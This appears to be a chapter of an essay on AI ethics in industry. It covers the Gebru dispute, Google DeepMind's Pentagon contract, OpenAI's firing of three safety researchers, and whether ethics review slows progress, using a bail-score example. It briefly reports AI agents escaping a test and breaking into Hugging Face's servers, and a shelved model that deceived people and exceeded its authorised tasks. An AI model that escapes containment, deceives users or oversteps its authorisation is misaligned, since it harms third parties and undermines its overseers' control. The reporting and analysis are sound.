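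Google had a point about the resignation, because someone who says she will leave unless her employer agrees to her terms gives it the chance to accept her resignation. The complaint about missing research is a much less convincing reason to withdraw the paper, because authors can add citations in an afternoon and reviewers at FAccT, an outside conference, accepted the paper. If Google did enforce a rule against Gebru that it ignored for others, the most likely reason is the paper's content. Nobody outside the company can be sure, but Google was judging criticism of technology it sold, a conflict of interest that a conference would normally try to avoid.

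### Google DeepMind and the Pentagon

Employees had more success in 2018, when thousands of them signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the US military analyse drone footage. Google dropped the contract and published a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. That year Dean and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's London AI laboratory DeepMind, signed a pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

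Google deleted the list in February 2025. In the announcement, Hassabis and a co-author wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together, including on national security.

The fullest account of the next conflict, a year later, is by a critic. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026), then a research scientist there, describes how he tried to stop the company from signing a military contract. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, a rival AI company, drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and accept "all lawful use" of its models. Anthropic refused, and later sued when the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Turner expected Google DeepMind to give way.

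Turner decided that a few people who were hard to replace would have more influence than a large crowd. About 250 colleagues signed his petition to Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which few executives at a rival would have done. According to a *New York Times* report that Turner quotes, the Google employees who signed the brief added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company.

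Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a seven-person review body, including two people from the division that sells cloud services. Under the proposal, the reviewers could delay a deal by at most ten days, and leaders could overrule them but would have to disclose this to AI staff in a yearly report. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Members of their team told Turner that he would not hear back for months, and news of Google's deal with the Pentagon came out on 27 April. Turner says that the contract's "should not" wording on uses of the AI does not bind the Pentagon.

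Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal. Some of DeepMind's staff also sought recognition for a union. Only Communication Workers Union members there could vote on this step, and 98% of them supported it. The union's campaign included plans for research strikes, in which staff would stop work on core products such as the Gemini assistant.

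Turner also reports that Hassabis defended the company, telling staff that "nothing's changed about our principles" and that Google had to work with governments. According to Turner, the test is now whether the benefits of a use substantially outweigh the harms. Hassabis had once tried to put DeepMind under a semi-independent board, but came to think that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He preferred to take part in the decisions himself.

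Google published a list of forbidden uses and then removed it, so the claim that nothing has changed is hard to believe. Someone could still reasonably prefer judgment to a list, since a flat ban on military work would rule out missile defence, which Turner's own proposal allowed. According to Turner, Google has stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so it could turn down a project that was plainly about weapons. But weighing benefits against harms requires some knowledge of the use. Under the contract Google signed, Turner thinks the military will probably run Gemini on its own isolated computers, where Google can't see what anyone asks it, so the company may never learn whether its AI helped to choose a target.

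Turner didn't see what executives said to each other, and he infers from the weakness of the final contract that Dean never threatened to resign. He also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that another company would have supplied the Pentagon. The OECD incident monitor's AI-written summary, *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), classes the deal as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm from it.

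Dean left Google in August 2026. Turner praised him for honouring his pledge but noted that no public information links his departure to the deal. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout* that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive at about the same time to become chairman.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dispute was about people whose job was to find problems. In July 2026 a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate. About two months later OpenAI fired three of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

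OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but did not say what they were or link them to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

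The researchers answered in an open letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, dealt with the accusations one at a time:

- Korbak posted online that OpenAI had told him, in person and not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing its policies while the investigation went on, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
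- Wang said that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. She had received it for recruiting, with permission, and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

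All three denied leaking information for a news article about how hard it was to monitor OpenAI's newest models. They said the article had damaged their own work.

The two sides may agree on more of the facts than it seems. Wang accepts that she opened an email not meant for her, and OpenAI could call that a violation even if it was an accident. Companies also have legitimate secrets, and someone who deals with outsiders all day has many chances to reveal one. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more secrets. But it has asked people to trust its verdict without seeing the evidence, and the only detailed account comes from the people it fired.

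As with Gebru, the company said the dispute was about procedure, while its critics said it was about the substance of their work. Outsiders can test such a claim by checking whether the company applied the same rule to people who caused it no trouble. Gebru's colleagues gave examples suggesting that her employer had not, but there is no comparable public evidence about OpenAI.

The dismissals could discourage other staff even if they were fair. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal last month is now a reason for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". A safety researcher who doesn't know which rule the three broke may stop talking to outside evaluators. OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing secrets by publishing clear rules on what staff may share with evaluators, as the letter asked.

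In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that staff could use an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline may help someone who has seen fraud, but it is less useful to a researcher with a technical concern, since only three or four people may know enough to have raised it.

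### When concern prevailed

Days before the dismissals became public, OpenAI shelved a model over safety concerns. It had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. It reportedly deceived people more often and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

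OpenAI gave up a planned model launch in a very competitive market, so the tests clearly had some power over releases. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. This is the company's own account and good publicity, but the shelved model is at least one example people can check.

However, this decision was easier than some. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI was still dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face break-in. In the sum above, a fault in this model would have cost OpenAI a great deal of its own money. The delay was also probably short, since the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

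The bail score is a harder test because it may satisfy the court that pays for it while harming defendants, who aren't customers. Google's decision on Project Maven is closer to that case, since the Pentagon was a willing customer and the people the drones might have harmed had no way to complain to Google. Google gave up the contract because its employees objected and it could not easily do without them.

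### Should people who object stay or leave?

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the companies that build the most powerful models. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), he addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that he had long played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He called this "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

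Employees of AI companies have good reason to distrust their own arguments for staying, because they have salaries, shares and friends there. That doesn't prove that staying is wrong, since a person can have a selfish motive for a correct belief.

Other people who left gave more practical reasons. Benton (2026), who left Anthropic to join METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because they would lose so much by falling behind. If he is right, even an excellent safety team can't fix the problem from inside one company. Fortune (2024) reported that when Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he said the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish and that people often dismiss warnings from the industry as hype.

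Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes what happens to safety and ethics teams as a familiar cycle. A company sets up such a team and listens to it for a while. Then commercial pressure grows, the team loses funding, and some members speak out. Finally, the company breaks up the team and announces that safety is now everyone's responsibility. People who join such a team early on should probably not assume that it will keep its influence.

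The case for staying is that insiders can know and do things outsiders can't. Even after OpenAI fired them, Korbak and colleagues did not tell their former coworkers to resign. They called researchers inside the company "a frontline defense" because insiders see risks first. They also mention a petition on the pace of AI development that 394 OpenAI employees had signed. Insiders ran the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and only they could have shelved it.

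Resignations also change who remains. Suppose 40 of a laboratory's 100 researchers would object to a risky release, and its managers give way if at least 30 do. If 15 of the objectors resign and only three of their 15 replacements would object, the laboratory has 28 objectors and the release goes ahead. The people who left may still have been right to go if they can achieve more elsewhere, but they have to weigh that against the loss of objectors inside the laboratory.

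Turner gives the best reply to the case for staying. Hassabis was in a position to influence every contract in the dispute, yet the military deal contained no binding limits. Turner asks when his position would ever secure such limits if it didn't then. Outsiders can't tell whether Hassabis prevented something worse. This weakens the criticism, but it also weakens the defence, because someone who claims influence that nobody can see could make the same claim after any decision.

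Turner also thinks that influence inside a company depends on a believable threat to leave. He wanted Dean to tell Google's chief executive that he could not stay if the company signed. Employees have little bargaining power if they would never resign, and they lose it once they do. The threat is most effective when the company can't easily replace the person making it. So Joseph Redmon might have had more influence over a computer vision company as a reluctant employee than he had by stopping on his own.

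Leaving a company doesn't guarantee that a researcher will speak up, either. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Turner asked several well-known researchers outside the companies for public statements. He reports that Bengio's office declined without giving a reason. An organisation for safe and ethical AI promised its members a vote on a statement and never held it. These people may have had good reasons, but despite their independence they were no more willing to act than Dean, who signed the legal brief while still working for Google.

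Safety staff inside AI companies and outside evaluators also need each other. METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI gave it access and a contact, Korbak. If everyone who cared about safety took Bengio's advice, evaluators would have to rely on staff who cared less. But if nobody took it, few experienced people would be available to work as evaluators, and there would be nobody to check companies' claims about themselves.

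Whether to stay also depends on the job. Someone who makes models more powerful adds to the risk every day they stay, so they need a stronger reason to stay than someone who runs safety tests that can stop a release. The developer of the bail score could decide in January what would justify resigning, such as a launch without error rates for each district, and tell a colleague. By April, with the launch a week away and the company promising to publish the figures later, it will be much easier to find a reason to stay.

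## Does attention to ethics slow technical progress, and when is the price worth paying?

A company that delays its bail score to publish error rates first will lose sales, and some defendants may stay in jail longer than they would have with a good score. People who say that ethics slows progress may mean that researchers spend hours on statements and reviews, that they drop or never begin some projects, or that benefits reach people later. The hours are the easiest to estimate, but they probably matter least.

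### The hours

In 2021, NeurIPS's ethics reviewers wrote at least 452 reviews, and the conference rejected or conditionally accepted nine main-track papers on ethical grounds, about one for every 50 reviews. Bengio and colleagues don't report how long a review took, but they write that reviewers often had to read the whole paper, although NeurIPS hadn't required this. If each review took three hours, the total was at least 1,356 hours, which is about eight months of full-time work for one person, or roughly 150 hours for each of the nine decisions.

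A hundred and fifty hours is a lot of time to spend for one condition on one paper, but the reviews had other benefits. Authors replied to 140 of them (31%), and some reported making significant improvements to their papers that nobody had required. Others may have taken more care because they expected a review. The 150 hours also leave out some work, such as the time that chairs spent on difficult cases and authors spent on their replies.

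Ethics review added less than 2% to the time spent on technical review, assuming that each of the 9,122 submissions received three technical reviews and that these also took three hours each. Technical reviewers would then have spent about 82,000 hours.

Authors' time adds up much faster than ethics reviewers' time. If answering the checklist's ethics questions took an hour per submission, authors spent 9,122 hours in total, nearly seven times as long as the ethics reviewers. With 30,709 submissions in 2026, a pointless question that takes ten minutes to answer would waste about 5,100 hours. Organisers who want to save time should therefore check their forms for pointless questions before they cut ethics reviewers.

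Estimates from medicine are no more reliable. In *Time and costs of the ethics approval process for retrospective studies*, Linderkamp, Papazacharias and colleagues (2026) used answers from ChatGPT and Gemini to estimate that applying for approval in Hanover takes 4 to 10 hours of work, and that the committee's work takes 4.5 to 8.5 hours.

*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) warns that a detailed ethics review can also delay the decision on a paper. NeurIPS avoided most of this delay in 2021 by running its ethics reviews while authors were responding to the technical reviews.

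### Projects that nobody starts

Projects that never start produce no papers to count, so evidence of research lost to ethical concerns tends to be anecdotal, like Joseph Redmon's departure from computer vision. In *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines*, a public health researcher speculated that review fees discourage independent or early-career researchers. Philippine ethics boards usually charge between $416 and $1,040 per application.

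Stanford's ethics review did not block any proposals in its first year, but some researchers may have left risky ideas out of their proposals or decided not to apply. The grantees who were interviewed were content with a one-page statement, but Bernstein and colleagues report that nearly all mentioned time constraints that would keep them away from a more burdensome process.

Dropping a project doesn't always slow progress. If the group with the court records stops predicting who will reoffend and studies why defendants miss their court dates, it is still doing research, possibly more useful than before. A count of abandoned projects is incomplete unless it also covers what the researchers did instead.

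### Benefits that arrive late

Medical researchers have tried to measure the cost of delay in lives. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, examines the best-known attempt, by Whitney and Schneider. They looked at ISIS-2, a trial of drugs against blood clots in people who had probably had a heart attack. American hospitals enrolled patients more slowly than British ones, and Whitney and Schneider blamed this on a requirement, which Britain did not have at the time, to get patients' fully informed consent. Their calculation was:

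19,633 patients a month × 5.6% reduction in deaths × 8 months × 75% uptake ≈ 6,600 lives

(They reported 6,538, presumably because they used unrounded figures.)

Hunter makes three objections:

- Researchers owe patients informed consent whether or not a committee demands it, so the time it takes is not a cost of ethics review.
- Whitney and Schneider chose a treatment that worked. Many trials find that a treatment doesn't, and a delay to those costs no lives.
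- Researchers do other useful work while they wait, so a delay to one project hardly reduces the total amount of research.

The point about consent is the strongest. If a laboratory could work faster by experimenting on people without telling them, few would call the time it spends asking for their consent wasted. The point about other work is weaker when one project matters far more than the rest, because finishing a minor survey early doesn't make up for a late vaccine. Hunter accepts that avoidable delays may cause some deaths, and wants committees to eliminate those delays.

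AI conferences can't delay most benefits by much, since researchers can put a paper online before anyone has reviewed it. The number of months in Whitney and Schneider's formula would therefore be close to zero. A review before funding or release can cause a real delay, such as the few weeks that OpenAI's customers waited for a replacement after the company shelved a model. The argument for speed therefore applies much more to reviews by companies and regulators than to an ethics paragraph at the end of a paper.

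### The case for speed

People notice the harm caused by haste much more easily than the harm caused by caution. Pearce (2026) makes this argument about medicine in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*. When an experimental drug injures a patient, everyone can see who was harmed, but nobody can name the patient who would have lived if a good drug had arrived a year earlier. The public therefore blames regulators for approving a bad drug but seldom for delaying a good one.

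The same could happen with the bail score. A man kept in jail because of a faulty score can hire a lawyer, but a man who is still in jail because a good score wasn't used may not know the score exists.

Pearce also cites an analysis of how much evidence a new drug should need. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of accepting a drug that doesn't work. For pancreatic cancer, the analysis found it best to allow a chance between 23.9% and 27.8%, because dying patients lose little by trying a useless drug but may lose years by missing an effective one. Rudner's argument from inductive risk applies here too, but in this case it supports less caution.

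Both sides cite the history of drug regulation. After the drug thalidomide caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies, the United States passed a law in 1962 that required rigorous trials. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) presents the law as a foundation of modern drug safety. Pearce cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who found in 1973 that the law had greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety.

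Peltzman's finding is a serious warning about rules adopted after a scandal. But he studied an agency that decides which drugs companies may sell, and Pearce tends to treat such agencies and ethics committees as one system. Min-Fu Tsan objected that Pearce had no data showing that ethics committees delay trials. Pearce (2026) answered in *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* that one reform had cut a committee's turnaround from 63 days to 18.8, so at least some of the delay was avoidable. That is a good argument for faster committees, but it doesn't show that a trial would be better without one.

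The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) applies the argument to AI with much less restraint. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls the resulting deaths "a form of murder". Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he also says that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, so slowing them down mostly hurts everybody else. He lists "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" among the names of what he describes as a sixty-year campaign against technology.

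Replying to Andreessen, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and what he thought about the lives AI could end. If 98% of a technology's benefits go to people other than its creators, much of its harm may fall on those people too, and Andreessen doesn't account for that.

The case for speed also assumes that people can fix harms as they appear. Pearce wants close monitoring after a treatment's release to replace much of the delay before it. The case assumes, too, that rivals won't wait. Andreessen writes that democracies with weak technology lose to autocracies. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which Eguiluz and colleagues quote, warned against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage".

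The argument about rivals is the replaceability argument applied to countries, and it has the same limits. It may be a good reason to continue research on cyber defence, but it gives little reason to rush the development of a bail score, because no foreign power gains if an American county spends another month checking its arrest records.

### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more careful case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks such an AI could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

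His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, then launching raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so when x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom then considers waiting while the technology gets safer. In most cases the best delay is a few years at most, though it can be much longer if the risk starts out very high and falls slowly. Very fast progress on safety favours an early launch because people needn't wait long, and so does very slow progress, because they gain little by waiting.

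He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, or rules might produce paperwork that slows useful applications without reducing the danger. He does not estimate how likely these outcomes are.

Haggstrom, a critic of the race to build superintelligence, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, leaves future generations for other work, and says that his analysis doesn't imply particular policies. If future generations also matter, the acceptable level of risk is therefore much lower than in his model.

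The paper is about superintelligence, so it can't show that conferences should drop their ethics reviews. But its point that a delay is worth more when people use it to improve safety applies to almost any technology. Defendants gain nothing if an ethics application merely sits in a queue for a month.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The AI Action Plan's phrase "at this early stage" touches on a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

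Before the county buys the bail score, the developer can change it in an afternoon. Five years after the purchase, the county may have dismissed the staff who used to interview defendants, and judges may have forgotten how they decided without the score. Other counties may have bought the score because this one did.

The court will also lack some of the evidence it needs to evaluate the bail score. It can observe its mistakes about the people it released, but it can't learn which of the Detained defendants would have been harmless if released. Monitoring a drug once it is on the market is much easier, since doctors can see what happens to the patients who take it.

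Some harms don't appear, and others appear too late for people to do much about them, which is the best reply to the claim that people can fix harms as they appear. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research finding that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used tool for automated stock trading. If regulators wait for full information, the damage may spread too far for them to stop.

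But the dilemma doesn't show that people should always act early. Early rules rest on guesses, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that early attempts to regulate online activity sometimes went too far. Collingridge was more interested in decisions that are easy to reverse. According to Genus and Stirling, his advice included keeping several options open, preferring technologies with low fixed costs when the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown, and still looking for errors after a technology is in use.

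The county, for example, could sign a one-year contract and keep its interviewers. It could also use the score in only some courtrooms, so that it can compare the results. These steps don't require predictions, so they are more useful than asking the developer to speculate further.

Collingridge also saw why people might not take such advice. Competition leads companies to improve the same technology instead of looking for alternatives, and experts who depend on a technology tend to defend it. In the 1930s, one leading authority's findings determined what level of lead exposure people considered safe, and the level was wrong. Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not explaining how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people influence. Defendants in jail, for example, would have particular trouble being heard.

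### How long can a court afford to wait?

A simple calculation shows when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose judges without a risk score needlessly detain 90 people a year. A working score lowers this to 60, with no change in missed reoffences, so each month of delay in introducing it leads to 30 / 12 = 2.5 more needless detentions. But there is a 30% chance that the score has a serious fault and would raise the yearly number to 110. A one-month test would find the fault, and the court would permanently drop a faulty score as soon as anyone noticed.

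If the company tests first, there is a 70% chance that the score was fine and the month was wasted, so the expected number of needless detentions is 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75. If it launches at once and a fault would take m months to notice, the expected number is 0.3 × (20 / 12) × m = 0.5m.

Launching at once and testing first cause the same harm on average when m is 3.5. Launching at once does less harm if the court would notice a fault within three and a half months; otherwise, the company should test first. If the court would take two years, launching at once causes an average of 12 needless detentions, compared with 1.75 for testing first.

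So people who want speed and people who want caution may agree on every value and disagree only about m. For a spelling checker, m might be a day, and a month of ethics review would be absurd. For the bail score, it could be years, since the court can't see its mistakes about the people it detains. But if the test took a year, the same calculation would justify launching without it, because waiting would be expected to lead to 21 needless detentions, more than the fault itself would.

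### Ethics as a limit

The calculation compares one person's months in jail with another's, which some people consider unacceptable. They treat ethics as a limit that no benefit can override, as the philosopher Hans Jonas did when he argued in 1969 that society should never sacrifice the welfare of research participants for the common good. NeurIPS's *Code of Ethics* contains a few limits of this kind, including the one against making weapons more lethal.

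One limit on the bail score might be that nobody should lose their liberty because of what other people with similar records did. Every version of the score would break this rule, however accurate, so the developer should not build it.

Limits are useful because people under pressure can't easily argue their way around them. A company with a launch date can usually find some benefit large enough to excuse a shortcut, but a researcher who has ruled out secret experiments on people doesn't need to estimate what the experiments would achieve.

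However, a limit can prevent an improvement. Without the score, judges needlessly detain 30 more people a year, and the harm to them matters as much as the harm to the people the score detains. Judges also rely on what earlier defendants did, only less openly, so a court that applied the rule consistently would have to stop detaining anyone as a risk. Some reformers would welcome that, but it is a much larger change than rejecting one piece of software. Pearce objects to Jonas on similar grounds, because patients outside a trial can die while researchers protect the people in it.

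### Ethics as one side of a balance

Someone who weighs expected good against expected harm would accept a tested score that results in 30 fewer needless detentions a year and the same number of missed reoffences. The choice doesn't depend on r, the weight of a missed reoffence, because that number doesn't change.

But suppose that judges alone needlessly detained 70 people in the heavily policed district and 20 in the other, and that with the score they needlessly detain 30 in each. The total falls from 90 to 60, but ten more people in the second district go to jail, and they might reasonably ask why they should be worse off so that the total can fall. Weighing benefits against harms can include fairness if someone gives it a weight, though people then have to agree on the weight.

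Bostrom's simplest model has the same problem in an extreme form. A 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than a guaranteed 40, but most people would refuse that bet. His later models partly account for this by giving each extra year less value than the one before.

Weighing a test's benefit against the delay also depends on estimates that often come from someone with a stake in the result, such as a manager who wants to launch by the spring. If the company puts the chance of a serious fault at 5% instead of 30%, the test is worth a month's delay only if a fault would take more than about 28 months to notice.

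### Ethics as part of good research

Ethics and progress conflict less if work that ignores ethics is worse work. Eguiluz and colleagues take this view, treating innovation as "inherently synonymous with responsible innovation". Some members of Stanford's panel discussed when a flawed method is itself an ethical problem. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of sociology, where wrong conclusions can damage trust in the field and lead to bad policy.

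This view works well for the bail score's data. Treating every arrest as an offence is both a scientific mistake and unfair, and correcting it makes the score more accurate and more just. The correction takes time, but it makes little sense to call that a delay caused by ethics. The score meets this standard once the developer has fixed the data and tested the score in both districts.

Good research can still do harm. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a government can use unbiased facial recognition to track down dissidents. Such a system would still work even if we defined it as "not innovation." That definition also obscures the fact that researchers sometimes have to give up accuracy or a publishable result to protect someone, and they should be able to say so.

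The three views give different verdicts on different versions of the score:

| Version of the score | Ethics as a limit | Ethics in a balance | Ethics as part of good research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every arrest as an offence, and nobody has tested it | Reject | Test first, unless the court would notice a fault within 3.5 months | Reject until the developer fixes it |
| Corrected and tested, with 30 fewer needless detentions a year | Reject | Accept | Accept |
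| Corrected and tested, but the county lowers the cut-off to fill an empty jail | Reject | Reject, unless r is very high | No objection to the research |

Better evidence about how likely a fault is, and how soon the court would notice it, could reduce disagreement about the untested version. It won't help much with the version that needlessly detains 30 fewer people, because both sides can accept every number and still disagree about whether a court may jail a man because of what other people did.
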